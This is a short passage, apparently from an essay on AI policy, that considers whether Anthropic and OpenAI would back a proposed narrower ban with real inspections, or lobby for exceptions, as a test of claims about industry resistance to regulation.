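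Casar's narrower ban could show how much of the resistance comes from fear of rivals. It resembles Amodei's speed limit, so Anthropic could support a version of it, but in Mowshowitz's reading it affects a central part of the company's business plan. If Anthropic and OpenAI backed a ban with real inspections that also slowed their own research, the third premise would look too strong. If they supported the principle but lobbied for exceptions that let their research continue at full speed, they would be doing what Luders predicts.
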